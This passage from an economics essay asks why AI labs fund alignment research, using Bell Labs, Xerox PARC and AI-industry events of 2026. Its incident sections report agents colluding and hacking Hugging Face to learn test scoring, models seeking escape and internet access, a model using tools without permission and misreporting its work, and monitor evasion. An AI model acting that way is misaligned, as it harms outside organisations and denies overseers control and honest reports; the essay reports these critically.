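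The bargaining theory predicts this when publishing becomes more costly to the company. In 2017 few people expected language models to become a large business, so Google gave up little by publishing. Once rivals were earning billions of dollars with Google's design, publishing a similar paper might have cost the company far more than it could save on the researchers' pay.

Most alignment papers reveal less about how to build a better product, so publishing them should do a company less commercial harm. A paper on how to detect deception in a model might help a rival make its models safer without helping it win many customers. But some alignment research finds faults in the company's own models. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports researchers' claims that DeepMind held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others,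 as well as work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's. If labs treat alignment results the same way, alignment researchers will not be able to publish some of the findings they consider most important.

Google has since lost several well-known scientists, but this does not show that the new rules drove them away. In a single week in June 2026, Noam Shazeer, who co-led the development of Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize for the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. Current and former employees told Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, that people left because rivals were offering a lot of money, DeepMind was behind in the AI race, and they wanted shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. Google used retention bonuses and extra shares to keep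 some staff, but employees thought these had not solved burnout. One engineer described working sixty-hour weeks for a long time.

Jumper and two other AlphaFold scientists had left by the end of July, when the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had disbanded the AlphaFold team, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*. AlphaFold was the kind of work that should appeal to someone with a taste for science, but the worldwide recognition it brought its scientists may have made them easier for a rival to hire.

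Evidence from other companies is also mixed on whether publicity helps them keep people. Shvadron found that companies kept more of their scientists when outsiders built on their papers. But INSEAD Knowledge describes research in which companies that more often announced early-stage research lost more of their top executives. The announcements showed other employers whom to recruit. Both findings could be true, since the first is about scientists and papers and the second is about executives and announcements.

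### A taste for the mission

Many alignment researchers chose the field because they think advanced AI could do great harm. They may care more about whether AI turns out well than about getting credit for a paper. They might also accept lower pay. Suppose a researcher would work on alignment at a lab for $600,000 a year but would want $800,000 for an equally interesting job building advertising software. The lab saves $200,000 a year because the researcher thinks alignment is important.

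The saving lasts only while the researcher believes the lab is a good place to do this work. Someone who wants to publish can check whether the company allows it, but someone who wants AI to be safe also has to judge the company's honesty, its plans and what its customers do with its models. If the researcher in the example loses faith in the lab, $600,000 is no longer enough. Even $800,000 may not be, because some people will not do work they consider harmful for any realistic salary.

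Several public resignations fit this description. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who co-led an alignment team at OpenAI, resigned and wrote on X that safety had taken second place to products. He also complained that his team had struggled to get computing power. Later that month he joined Anthropic, a rival. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left the same year and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said that it would not take back former employees' shares.

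Others left over how their employer behaved outside the laboratory. Google agreed in April 2026 to let the US Department of Defense use its models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Nolan reports that Alex Turner, who had worked on DeepMind's safety team for more than two years, resigned in June and said the deal had prompted him to leave. He wrote publicly that he had argued against it inside the company for months without success. A larger budget for the safety team would not have answered his objection. A lab that hires people for their commitment to a mission may therefore have to change its business to keep them, which could cost much more than the lab saves on their pay.

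In February 2026, safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic quit publicly within about a week, according to *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026). Anthropic presents itself as unusually concerned with safety, so a reputation for this does not prevent such departures. It may even make them more likely, because people who join a company for its principles have more reason to leave when they think it has broken them.

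Scientists who care about a lab's mission may also want to publish their work. When Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, he said one reason was that he wanted more freedom to publish. He worked on policy rather than alignment, but an alignment researcher could have the same concern. If a method would make everyone's models safer, much of the benefit is lost when one lab keeps it to itself. An alignment researcher might accept a six-month delay on a paper about faster training but object to the same delay on a paper about a dangerous flaw.

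These cases show that some people in AI safety care about more than money, but they don't show how many, because researchers who leave quietly for higher pay don't attract press coverage, and neither do those who stay. The resignations are also weak evidence about whether alignment researchers earn less than equally able colleagues. To find out, someone would have to repeat Stern's study, comparing the pay for alignment jobs and other research jobs offered to the same people.

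Even a large discount on salaries would not by itself justify an alignment team. A drug company hires chemists to make drugs, and letting them publish helps it recruit them. For an alignment researcher, the research that makes the job attractive is also the work the lab is paying for. If the lab has no use for the results, hiring the researcher for $600,000 instead of $800,000 still wastes $600,000. The saving matters only if the research is nearly worth its cost, or if the researcher also does other work the lab needs.

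### Whether other staff choose a lab for its safety work

An alignment team could also help a lab hire and keep people on its other teams. Most of a lab's researchers and engineers work on making its models more capable. If some of them prefer an employer that takes safety seriously, the lab may be able to pay them less or keep them longer.

Even a small effect on pay or retention would be worth a lot of money. Suppose a lab employs 1,000 capabilities staff at an average of $1 million a year and spends $30 million a year on a thirty-person alignment team. The team pays for itself if it lowers the pay that capabilities staff require by 3 per cent, or if it prevents thirty departures a year that would each have cost the lab $1 million in recruitment and lost work. The lab would then have a reason to keep the team even if it had no other use for the research.

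Some staff outside safety teams seem to care about such matters. More than 580 Google employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking the company to reconsider its military deal, and some London staff began a campaign for union recognition. But Nolan also reports that many employees barely noticed the deal. Signing a letter is a much smaller step than leaving a job, and the signatories were a tiny share of Google's workforce. They were also objecting to how the military might use AI, so the letter is weak evidence of whether they would miss an alignment team.

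Employees mostly gave Nolan money, burnout and falling behind as reasons for the moves from DeepMind to OpenAI and Anthropic. One former employee did say that Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, was a less inspiring leader than Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Some people may join Anthropic because they admire its leaders' views on safety, but also because its models are good and its shares are rising. These motives are hard to separate while the company is doing well. If its shares stopped rising, we would learn more about how many of its staff had come for the safety work.

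Labs may also attract these staff without spending much on alignment. A capabilities engineer who wants to work for a responsible company may be satisfied by a well-known safety team of ten and never ask whether it should have thirty. In the example above, if ten people had the same effect on hiring as thirty, the other twenty would cost $20 million without helping recruitment. Safety researchers can better judge whether a team is large enough and whether managers listen to it. When they resign in public, their colleagues in capabilities can learn what they thought.

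## Research as an option on later projects

Research helps a company learn and hire while it is under way, and its results can later help managers judge whether a much larger project is worth starting. Option value is the value of being able, but not obliged, to start that project once managers know whether it is worthwhile. Economists borrowed the idea from finance, where an option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price. The owner buys the share if it rises above that price, and otherwise loses only what the option cost.

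Any plan has an expected value, which is the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely they are. Option value is the amount by which that average rises when managers can change the plan after learning something. An option pays out when things go well, so it can be worth buying even for a company that doesn't mind risk. This makes it different from insurance, whose buyers accept a small average loss to avoid a large one if things go badly.

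### A worked example

Suppose research costs $10 million and has a 10 per cent chance of showing that a $50 million project would be worth $200 million. Otherwise the project is worth nothing. A company that commits to both at the outset spends $60 million for an average return of $20 million, so it expects to lose $40 million.

If the company does the research first and builds only after a good result, it has a one-in-ten chance of making $150 million from the project. That chance is worth $15 million and the research costs $10 million, so the company expects to gain $5 million. The research is therefore worth funding, even though the company will lose its $10 million nine times out of ten.

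More uncertainty makes the research more valuable. Suppose the project has a 5 per cent chance of being worth $400 million, instead of a 20 per cent chance of being worth $100 million. Its average value is still $20 million, and committing to everything at once still loses $40 million on average. But researching first now gains $7.5 million on average instead of breaking even, because the company profits from the larger payoff and still loses only $10 million when the research fails.

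The option is worth less if the profit comes later. If the company could earn 10 per cent a year elsewhere, a profit of $150 million in three years is worth about $113 million today, and the expected gain from researching first falls to $1.3 million. If the profit is five years away, the company expects to lose $0.7 million.

A rival that can use the same finding may remove the company's gain. If competition cuts the project's value from $200 million to $150 million, the company only breaks even. If it cuts the value to $100 million for each company, the one that did the research expects to lose $5 million and the rival, which paid nothing for the research, expects to gain $5 million, so each would rather let the other do the research.

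The example also assumes that the research gives the right answer. If one in ten worthless projects looks good, the company has a 9 per cent chance of spending $50 million on a failure. This costs $4.5 million on average and leaves an expected gain of only $0.5 million.

### Xerox and its Palo Alto laboratory

Xerox, the American photocopier company, opened its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in 1970, partly to prepare for offices that used less paper. During the 1970s, PARC's researchers gave Xerox an early option on personal computing by building the Alto, a personal computer with a mouse and a graphical screen, and Ethernet, a way of linking computers in an office.

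Xerox did try to use this work. In 1981 it launched the Star, a computer based on it, at more than $16,000 per workstation. Apple, whose staff had visited PARC in 1979, brought out the Macintosh in 1984 for about $2,500. Xerox had received the right to buy some Apple shares before Apple went public, but their value was small compared with what Apple made from graphical computers. Robert Metcalfe, one of Ethernet's inventors, left Xerox to found the networking company 3Com.

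The value of an option depends on what its owner can do with it. Xerox knew how to supply copiers to large offices but had little experience selling cheap computers. Suppose the project in the example would be worth $200 million to a computer company but only $60 million to Xerox. A good result would then earn Xerox $10 million after building costs, so a one-in-ten chance of it would be worth $1 million, far less than the research cost. A diversified firm has more ways to use an unexpected finding, but it still has to be good at the business the finding leads to.

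The laser printer alone may well have repaid Xerox's spending on PARC, but it did so "many times over", as PARC's defenders claim, only if the profit margin was high or sales reached tens of billions of dollars. Xerox began selling its 9700 laser printer in 1977, and laser printing is usually said to have brought the company billions of dollars. That figure is for sales, and only profit can repay a laboratory. PARC employed a few hundred people. If 300 people cost $100,000 each per year, ten years of research cost $300 million. At a profit of ten cents per dollar of sales, Xerox needed $3 billion of printer sales to recover that. If the profits came on average ten years after the spending, it needed nearly $8 billion of sales to earn 10 per cent a year on its money.

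It is also unclear how much credit PARC deserves for the printer. Gary Starkweather began working on it at another Xerox laboratory, in Webster, New York, where his managers discouraged him, and he moved to PARC in 1971. PARC deserves some credit for keeping an existing option alive. But the printer's profits don't show that Xerox was right to pay for the computer research, unless nobody could have told beforehand which project would succeed. The printer was much closer to Xerox's business from the start than the computer research was.

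### Stating the option in advance

The standard objection to justifying research by its option value is that the argument can defend any project after the fact. Supporters can point to the profits when a project succeeds, and when it fails they can say that most options expire and the company was still right to buy this one. A manager who accepts both answers can never discover that the laboratory is a waste of money.

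To make the claim testable, a company has to write down before the research starts which later project it is for, what that project would cost and earn, and who would pay for it. It also has to write down in advance how likely a good result is, what result would count as good, and when someone will decide whether to go ahead with the project. Xerox could have asked in 1973 which division would sell a personal computer, and at what price.

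A company can learn little about such a forecast from one failure, but more from the results of many projects. If each project has a 10 per cent chance of success, a company that runs ten has a 35 per cent chance that all of them fail. With forty projects that chance is only 1.5 per cent, so a company whose forty projects all failed should conclude that its forecasts were too optimistic.

An alignment team could make a forecast of this kind. It might propose spending $5 million by June to test whether a new training method stops a model from exceeding its permissions. If the violation rate was below 1 per cent in tests the team did not design, the lab would spend $20 million on using the method in its next model. Managers could not check whether a proposal to "keep options open for advanced AI" had succeeded.

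### Incidents and pauses in 2026

In July 2026, some AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that their main aim seemed to be to find out how the test was scored.

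OpenAI paused some of its training in August and moved resources towards safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, and then paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic also delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns.

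In September an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, teams of agents tried to escape from OpenAI's restricted systems and found previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed these, blocked internet access and resumed training on 1 October.

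Also in late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. But in internal tests the model tried to use a tool or service without proper permission and was more likely than earlier models to give misleading accounts of what it had done, according to Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026).

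Like the research in the worked example, the tests gave OpenAI the choice to stop, in this case before releasing a model that might have harmed customers. Suppose a release has an 80 per cent chance of earning $400 million and a 20 per cent chance of losing $2 billion. Releasing without a test loses $80 million on average, so the lab would do better not to release. A reliable test lets the lab release only the profitable models, which earns $320 million on average, so the lab should be willing to pay up to that amount for the test.

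Real tests are less reliable. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without the safeguards used in public products, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that in simulations by the UK government's AI Security Institute, an early version of GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had switched off OpenAI's filters against hacking, so customers would not have seen the same rate. Still, a lab that relied on OpenAI's test alone would have been too confident, and research that produces better tests would be worth more to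 it.

### What it is worth to make a model releasable

When a lab shelves a model, the money it spent on training is gone whether or not it later releases the model. The amount it should pay to fix the model therefore depends on how much more it would earn with the fix than without it, which may not be much if it can train a replacement quickly.

OpenAI seems to have lost much less than the whole cost of GPT-6.1 Astra when it shelved the model. Origo reports that the company can use the model's base for further training. One commentator claims in *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* that OpenAI could train GPT-6.1 largely within a week, though this figure doesn't come from the company's accounts. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months after shelving GPT-6.1, so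 the main loss was probably the delay.

Anthropic's sales give an idea of what a delay costs a large lab. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that the company had sales of $11.6 billion from April to June 2026, or about $3.9 billion a month. Suppose a lab of this size releases a model two months late, and the model would have raised its sales by 5 per cent. The lab would lose nearly $400 million in sales, or about $200 million after costs if serving the customers would have taken half the money. A thirty-person alignment team costing $30 million a year would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of such a delay by 15 percentage points. If the model would have raised sales by only 1 per cent, the team would have to lower the chance by more than 75 points.

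Only the sales figure comes from the accounts, and the team's computing power would be an extra cost. The calculation also leaves out idle equipment. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or about $49 million a day. If a fifth of that capacity sat idle during an 11-day pause, Anthropic would waste about $110 million. So a delay or pause could plausibly cost a lab of this size between tens and hundreds of millions of dollars.

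A delay costs an AI lab more when its rivals keep working. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will not slow development unilaterally. If every lab stopped for the same two months, each would lose fewer customers than if it stopped alone, and avoiding a pause would be worth less to it.

Not all of this money would go to alignment research, because some fixes are ordinary security work. OpenAI prepared to resume training by patching software and cutting off internet access. According to its *Path to Astra*, OpenAI also believes the safeguards it already used in public products would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. But customers buy agents to use websites and other software, so a lab can't cut off a commercial model's access in the same way. Getting the model to stay within its permissions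 is therefore worth more for these products.

A lab can also release a model without fully solving the problem. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how the model reported its work to users. Yet Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI acknowledged GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. The two models performed similarly on most other alignment tests. Because the lab sets its own standard for release, it will pay for a fix only as long as it prefers delaying the model to lowering the standard.

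The new safeguards also did not end the need for outside checks. In October, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research disclosed weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

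### Research on more distant systems

Option value gives a lab more reason to fix its next model than to study systems that may exist in ten years. A project with a 10 per cent chance of preventing a $200 million delay to the next model is worth $20 million. If the delay is ten years away, the project is worth about $8 million at a 10 per cent discount rate, or about $4 million if the lab also has only an even chance of still competing by then. Rivals will also have had ten years to read the results, which further reduces the project's value to the lab.

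Fast progress weakens this argument, because problems that sound distant may arrive within a few product cycles. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first publicly released model to meet the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, a measure of how much a model could speed up AI research. OpenAI warns that such a model could alter the results of experiments that researchers later rely on. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. A lab that uses such models in its own research has an immediate reason to pay for ways of catching sabotage.

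Even if the danger is close, a company cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost the world $100 trillion, and research would lower its probability by one in ten thousand. The research is worth $10 billion to the world, but at most $100 million to a lab worth $1 trillion. If the research costs $500 million, a lab that counts only its own losses will not pay for it.

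## Research as a defence of a company's political position

Governments can destroy much of a company's value by breaking it up, capping its prices or banning it from selling a product. A company may therefore fund research partly to give officials and the public a reason to leave its structure or privileges alone. If a break-up would cost a company $2 billion, and a respected laboratory lowers the chance of one from 20 to 15 per cent, the laboratory is worth $100 million to the company even if it never produces anything to sell.

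Research done to defend a company's political position differs from research required by law, and from lobbying, in which a company pays people to argue its case. Lobbyists can cite a laboratory's discoveries, but the company may have funded the research for other reasons. The political benefit explains only the research that the company would not have done without that benefit.

If a company funds research to protect a monopoly, the research loses its purpose once the monopoly is gone. But even a company without excess profits needs the government to let it operate, and research that helps it keep that permission may still be worth paying for.

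### How telephone subscribers paid for Bell Labs

AT&T had a dominant market position to defend. In 1956 it controlled 98 per cent of America's long-distance telephone facilities and 85 per cent of the local ones (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, 2017). Its local operating companies bought equipment from its manufacturing subsidiary, Western Electric, which used research from Bell Labs. The whole group was known as the Bell System.

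Regulators let telephone companies charge enough to cover their costs and earn a fair return on their investment. Suppose a company has costs of $900 million and an allowed return of $100 million, so it collects $1 billion from subscribers. If it spends another $20 million on research and the regulators accept this as a cost, it can collect $1.02 billion, so its subscribers pay for the research and its profit stays the same.

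Some of the money reached Bell Labs through a charge on the operating companies. Arno Penzias, by then head of research there, described it at a seminar recorded in the MIT Research Program on Communications Policy's *Research at Bell* (1984). AT&T had received 2.5 per cent of all phone bills for central services and spent part of this on research. State regulators approved the arrangement, according to the National Research Council's *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (2006).

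Bolter, McConnaughey and colleagues report that the operating companies paid $464.5 million for fundamental research and systems engineering in 1982. Western Electric paid for the design of particular products, which took 60 per cent of the Labs' budget in 1979. The operating companies bought those products, so subscribers probably paid much of that cost too.

Bell Labs spent over $500 million on non-military research and development in 1974, or about 2 per cent of AT&T's gross revenue, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The End of AT&T*. A competitor without a laboratory could have charged about 2 per cent less, but AT&T had few competitors. In Physics Today's *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money*, Michael Riordan argues that AT&T's steady income let managers support risky projects that might not pay off for decades. Butler (2010), in a reply with the same title, agrees that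 monopolies could fund basic research "as good corporate citizens", but adds that AT&T often delayed using the results. This is close to the patronage explanation, except that much of the money came from subscribers rather than shareholders.

### The 1949 antitrust suit

In January 1949 the US government sued AT&T for shutting competitors out of the market for telephone equipment. The government wanted to separate Western Electric from AT&T, split Western Electric into three competing companies, and require AT&T to license its patents to anyone for a reasonable fee.

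AT&T's most useful ally was the Department of Defense. Bell Labs had worked on radar and many other military projects during the Second World War, and AT&T later ran Sandia National Laboratories, which developed nuclear weapons. In 1952 AT&T used the department's support to get the government's antitrust case frozen during the Korean War. After Dwight Eisenhower became president in 1953, AT&T pressed the government to drop the case, arguing that the Bell System was too important to national defence to break up. Charles Wilson, the secretary of defense, wrote to the attorney general that separating Western Electric would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation".

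By early 1954 AT&T's shares had gained about 11 per cent relative to other companies in the Dow Jones index. The shares jumped in March, around the time AT&T's managers met the attorney general to discuss settling the case. If the case explains the whole gain, investors thought a mild settlement was worth about a tenth of the company's value.

AT&T might have got a mild settlement without Bell Labs. Stanley Barnes, who ran antitrust enforcement under Eisenhower, wanted to resolve as many of the 144 cases he had inherited as possible, according to History of Computer Communications' *The U.S. vs. Western Union Lawsuit*. He thought confining AT&T to the regulated telephone business was enough. The Federal Judicial Center notes that the Federal Communications Commission, which regulated long-distance service, had not called for AT&T to be split up either. A congressional committee that investigated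 the settlement later blamed both the attorney general's lack of determination and the Defense Department's lobbying.

The Defense Department also intervened because it needed AT&T's radar, missile and nuclear weapons work, and it might not have done so for a laboratory that did only basic research. Basic research probably helped AT&T's case mainly by attracting scientists who could also do military work.

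### The 1956 settlement

AT&T and the government settled in January 1956 through a consent decree, an agreement that a court can enforce. AT&T kept Western Electric and Bell Labs. In return, it had to license its existing patents free to any applicant, except three large companies that already had licensing agreements with it. It could charge reasonable fees for later patents. The decree also barred AT&T from every business other than telecommunications.

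The trade magazine Broadcasting Telecasting reported that AT&T's president, Cleo Craig, called the terms "severe" but pointed out that manufacturing, research and telephone operations would stay together. AT&T had offered to license its patents for a fee after the attorney general asked for concessions that would do the company "no real injury".

The free licences covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3 per cent of all unexpired US patents. Watzinger and colleagues counted how often other companies' new patents cited Bell's. They compared 4,533 Bell patents with patents from the same year and field that had been cited equally often before the suit. From 1955 to 1960, other companies cited the Bell patents 17 per cent more often than they would have without the decree. Citations rose 32 per cent among young, small companies and individual inventors, and 6 per cent among everyone else. They did not rise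 among companies that already had agreements with AT&T, which suggests that the free licences caused the increase.

The increase did not extend to telephone equipment, the industry targeted by the suit. A company could now use Bell's patents to make a telephone, but AT&T's operating companies would not connect the telephone to their network. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in the published version of the study, also found a lasting rise in innovation only outside telecommunications. AT&T's concession helped other industries and left its own monopoly largely intact.

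AT&T kept expanding Bell Labs after the suit ended. The staff grew from 10,000 in 1955 to 15,000 in 1965, while AT&T's revenue roughly doubled. Bell Labs also shifted towards telecommunications, the only business AT&T could still enter. So AT&T seems to have chosen research it could use, and did not need an active lawsuit to keep paying for it. But AT&T still needed regulators to approve its prices, so the laboratory may have remained politically useful.

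### The break-up of 1984

The government sued AT&T again in 1974. It wanted the company to give up Western Electric and some or all of its local operating companies, but left the question of Bell Labs for later, according to History of Computer Communications. The Online Archive of California's *Guide to the United States of America v. American Telephone & Telegraph* lists Bell Labs and the importance of private innovation among the main themes of the case papers. The expert witnesses included the laser pioneers Charles Townes and Arthur Schawlow, and the economist Nathan Rosenberg, who later asked why firms do basic research with their own money. AT&T also relied on economic theory associated with Bell Labs and Princeton University.

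*The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) recounts that the Defense Department again pressed for a settlement, as did the Reagan administration. But William Baxter, the official in charge of the case, believed that regulation gave companies an incentive to monopolise, and he insisted on going to trial. In January 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its local operating companies, and they were separated at the start of 1984. AT&T kept Western Electric and most of Bell Labs. Bell Labs had made even more famous discoveries by then than it had by 1956, but this did not persuade Baxter to leave the company whole.

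The break-up ended AT&T's local monopoly and the charge on the operating companies. AT&T then paid for Bell Labs as a corporate expense shared among its remaining businesses. Penzias said in April 1984 that the laboratory had about 18,000 staff, as many as in 1980, and was growing again. It was giving up basic research in economics, because most of that work had been about regulation and AT&T had shed most of its regulated business.

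Within months of losing its regulated local business, AT&T was dropping the research most closely tied to that business while keeping the rest. This is the best evidence that some of the research had a political motive. But even the economics research was not purely political, since a regulated company also needs economists to help it set prices.

Noll (1987), in *Bell system R&D activities*, found no major changes in staffing or funding after the break-up. According to his later figures, cited by the National Research Council, AT&T and the other former Bell companies had 1,200 researchers in 1981, 1,920 in 1997 and 1,570 in 2001. Some of the growth may have come from Bellcore, a laboratory the local companies set up together. Spending on research and development rose from $3.2 billion in 1981 to $6 billion in 2001, but consumer prices nearly doubled over that period. Unless the spending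 figures already allow for inflation, real spending hardly changed.

The kind of research at Bell Labs changed before the amount did. The National Research Council traces the decline of long-term, fundamental work there to AT&T's break-up, when the company began to face more competition and expected prices to fall. Penzias predicted that Bell Labs would patent more discoveries before publishing them and put less technical detail in its reports. He said AT&T had given some information away while it was barred from other industries, but would sell or trade what it knew now that it could enter them.

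The break-up turned out better than many people had feared. Watzinger and Schnitzer estimate that it cut the Bell companies' patenting by 24 per cent, but not the number of their most important patents. Other companies patented so much more that total US patenting in telecommunications rose by 19 per cent. This weakens the argument that the country needed the monopoly to support Bell's laboratory.

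At the end of 1995 AT&T decided to split up again, and most of Bell Labs went to Lucent, a new company that made telephone equipment. MIT Technology Review's *Bell Labs Is Dead, Long Live Bell Labs* reports that only about 1,300 of a staff of 24,000 were researchers, and most of the others worked on development. Lucent funded Bell Labs at about 1 per cent of its revenue, and its research spending fell as the company shrank. At that rate, a company whose sales fell from $30 billion to $10 billion would cut its research from $300 million to $100 million.

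If AT&T had funded Bell Labs mainly to protect its monopoly, it should have cut research soon after losing its local monopoly in 1984. The number of researchers fell only years later, after competition had reduced what the former Bell companies could earn, so money explains the decline better than politics does. But the two explanations are hard to separate fully, because AT&T lost its guaranteed income at the same time as the local monopoly and still had to deal with regulators over long-distance calls. Falling sales also reduce both what research is worth to a company and what the company can afford.

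### Safety research in AI politics

AI labs need governments to let them train and sell their models, though they have no legally protected monopoly like AT&T's. They have used their safety work to argue both for and against regulation. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate committee that the company had tested GPT-4 for more than six months before releasing it, and proposed a government agency to license the most capable models. Two months later Dario Amodei of Anthropic described to the Senate his company's research on whether AI could help people make biological weapons, and called for mandatory testing.

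In March 2025, OpenAI asked the US federal government to protect AI companies from state laws if the companies voluntarily gave it access to their models. This comes close to offering safety work in exchange for lighter regulation. But much of the work that labs cite in such arguments is about people misusing models, so political defence gives labs less reason to fund alignment research than how much they talk about safety might suggest.

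AT&T had only itself to defend, whereas a law on advanced AI would affect several labs at once. Suppose avoiding such a law would be worth $200 million to each of five labs, and a $30 million research programme would lower the chance of it passing by 10 percentage points. The programme would be worth $100 million to the labs together but only $20 million to each, so no lab would fund it alone just to avoid the law. AT&T faced a similar problem once it had competitors. In *The future of AT&T Bell Labs and telecommunications research*, Noll (1991) argued that it was no longer fair for AT&T to pay for most of the industry's research, and proposed a tax on all telephone companies to fund a shared institute.

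Alignment research can also damage a lab's political position. The transistor could only make AT&T look good, but a paper showing that a lab's model deceives its users may persuade legislators that the lab needs supervision. A lab that funds research only for its political benefits will prefer projects likely to reassure people, and may want to keep its worst results private. It might still publish some bad news, because officials would trust it less if outsiders found the problem first.

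### Whether safety rules keep out smaller rivals

Some critics think the labs exaggerate the dangers of AI to get rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. Economists call it regulatory capture when a company gets regulators to serve its interests instead of the public's. In October 2023 Yann LeCun of Meta accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of lobbying for regulation that would leave a few companies in control of AI. Two years later David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulation that would damage start-ups.

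A rule can favour large companies even if it applies equally to everyone. If required tests cost $5 million a year, a lab with $10 billion in sales spends 0.05 per cent of its revenue on them, while a start-up with $10 million in sales spends half. The large lab may gain more from losing the start-up as a competitor than it spends on the tests, especially if it already employs people who can do them.

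The labs answer that they want small companies exempted. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that new rules should not hold back start-ups or open-source developers. In reply to Sacks, Amodei said that Anthropic had supported a California law whose main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. He added that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers.

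An exemption of this kind makes it hard to argue that the California law was meant to crush start-ups. It does not rule out self-interest, because a lab can still benefit from rules that cost its large rivals more. Critics have interests too. Meta, for example, was giving away its models when LeCun made his accusation, and strict rules might have stopped it. A company can profit from a rule that addresses a real danger, so we can't judge from the labs' motives whether AI is dangerous.

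### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Several labs' AI agents had recently hacked into other companies. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Amodei and OpenAI's Altman had been asking for government guardrails, while Trump argued for light regulation.

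The companies promised four things:

- controls to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and to stop the models from hacking into systems
- an internal team to check that these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess them
- an independent committee of the board to receive reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord is voluntary and contains no penalties. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it sets no common testing method, so companies can choose their own. It also does not specify who will choose the auditors. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, called Trump unserious about AI's risks.

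None of the four promises commits a lab to a set amount of alignment research. The voluntary commitments that seven AI companies made at the White House in July 2023 did include a promise to prioritise research on the risks AI poses to society. Under the new accord, a lab could monitor its models closely and shut down any that misbehave without studying why. However, the companies promised to ensure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). If monitoring and restricted access cannot ensure this, a lab that intends to keep the promise will need alignment research.

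The accord is weak evidence that officials reward such research. All six companies signed the same text, so a lab gained no extra privileges by publishing more alignment work than the others. The labs involved in the hacking incidents were still included. Trump already favoured light regulation, and might have offered the same terms if the labs had done much less research. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said the accord should give people more confidence that the technology will work as intended, but a promise can raise confidence before anyone has tested the controls.

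Officials are more likely to reward the research itself when they can judge its results. The Defense Department supported AT&T in the 1950s because it used the radar and weapons the company developed. Most legislators cannot tell whether a new alignment method works, so they have to rely on a lab's reputation or on outside experts. If auditors test models rigorously and officials act on the findings, a lab will have a political reason to pay for the research it needs to pass. But a small team and a well-written safety report may be enough to protect a lab's political position if it can choose a lenient auditor.

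## Demonstrations and publications aimed at customers

Customers, like legislators, often cannot judge a company's technology for themselves. A hospital buying software for its doctors can't easily tell which supplier has the best engineers, since every supplier will claim to have them. A company can try to convince the hospital by publicly doing something that a weaker company could not do, which economists call signalling.

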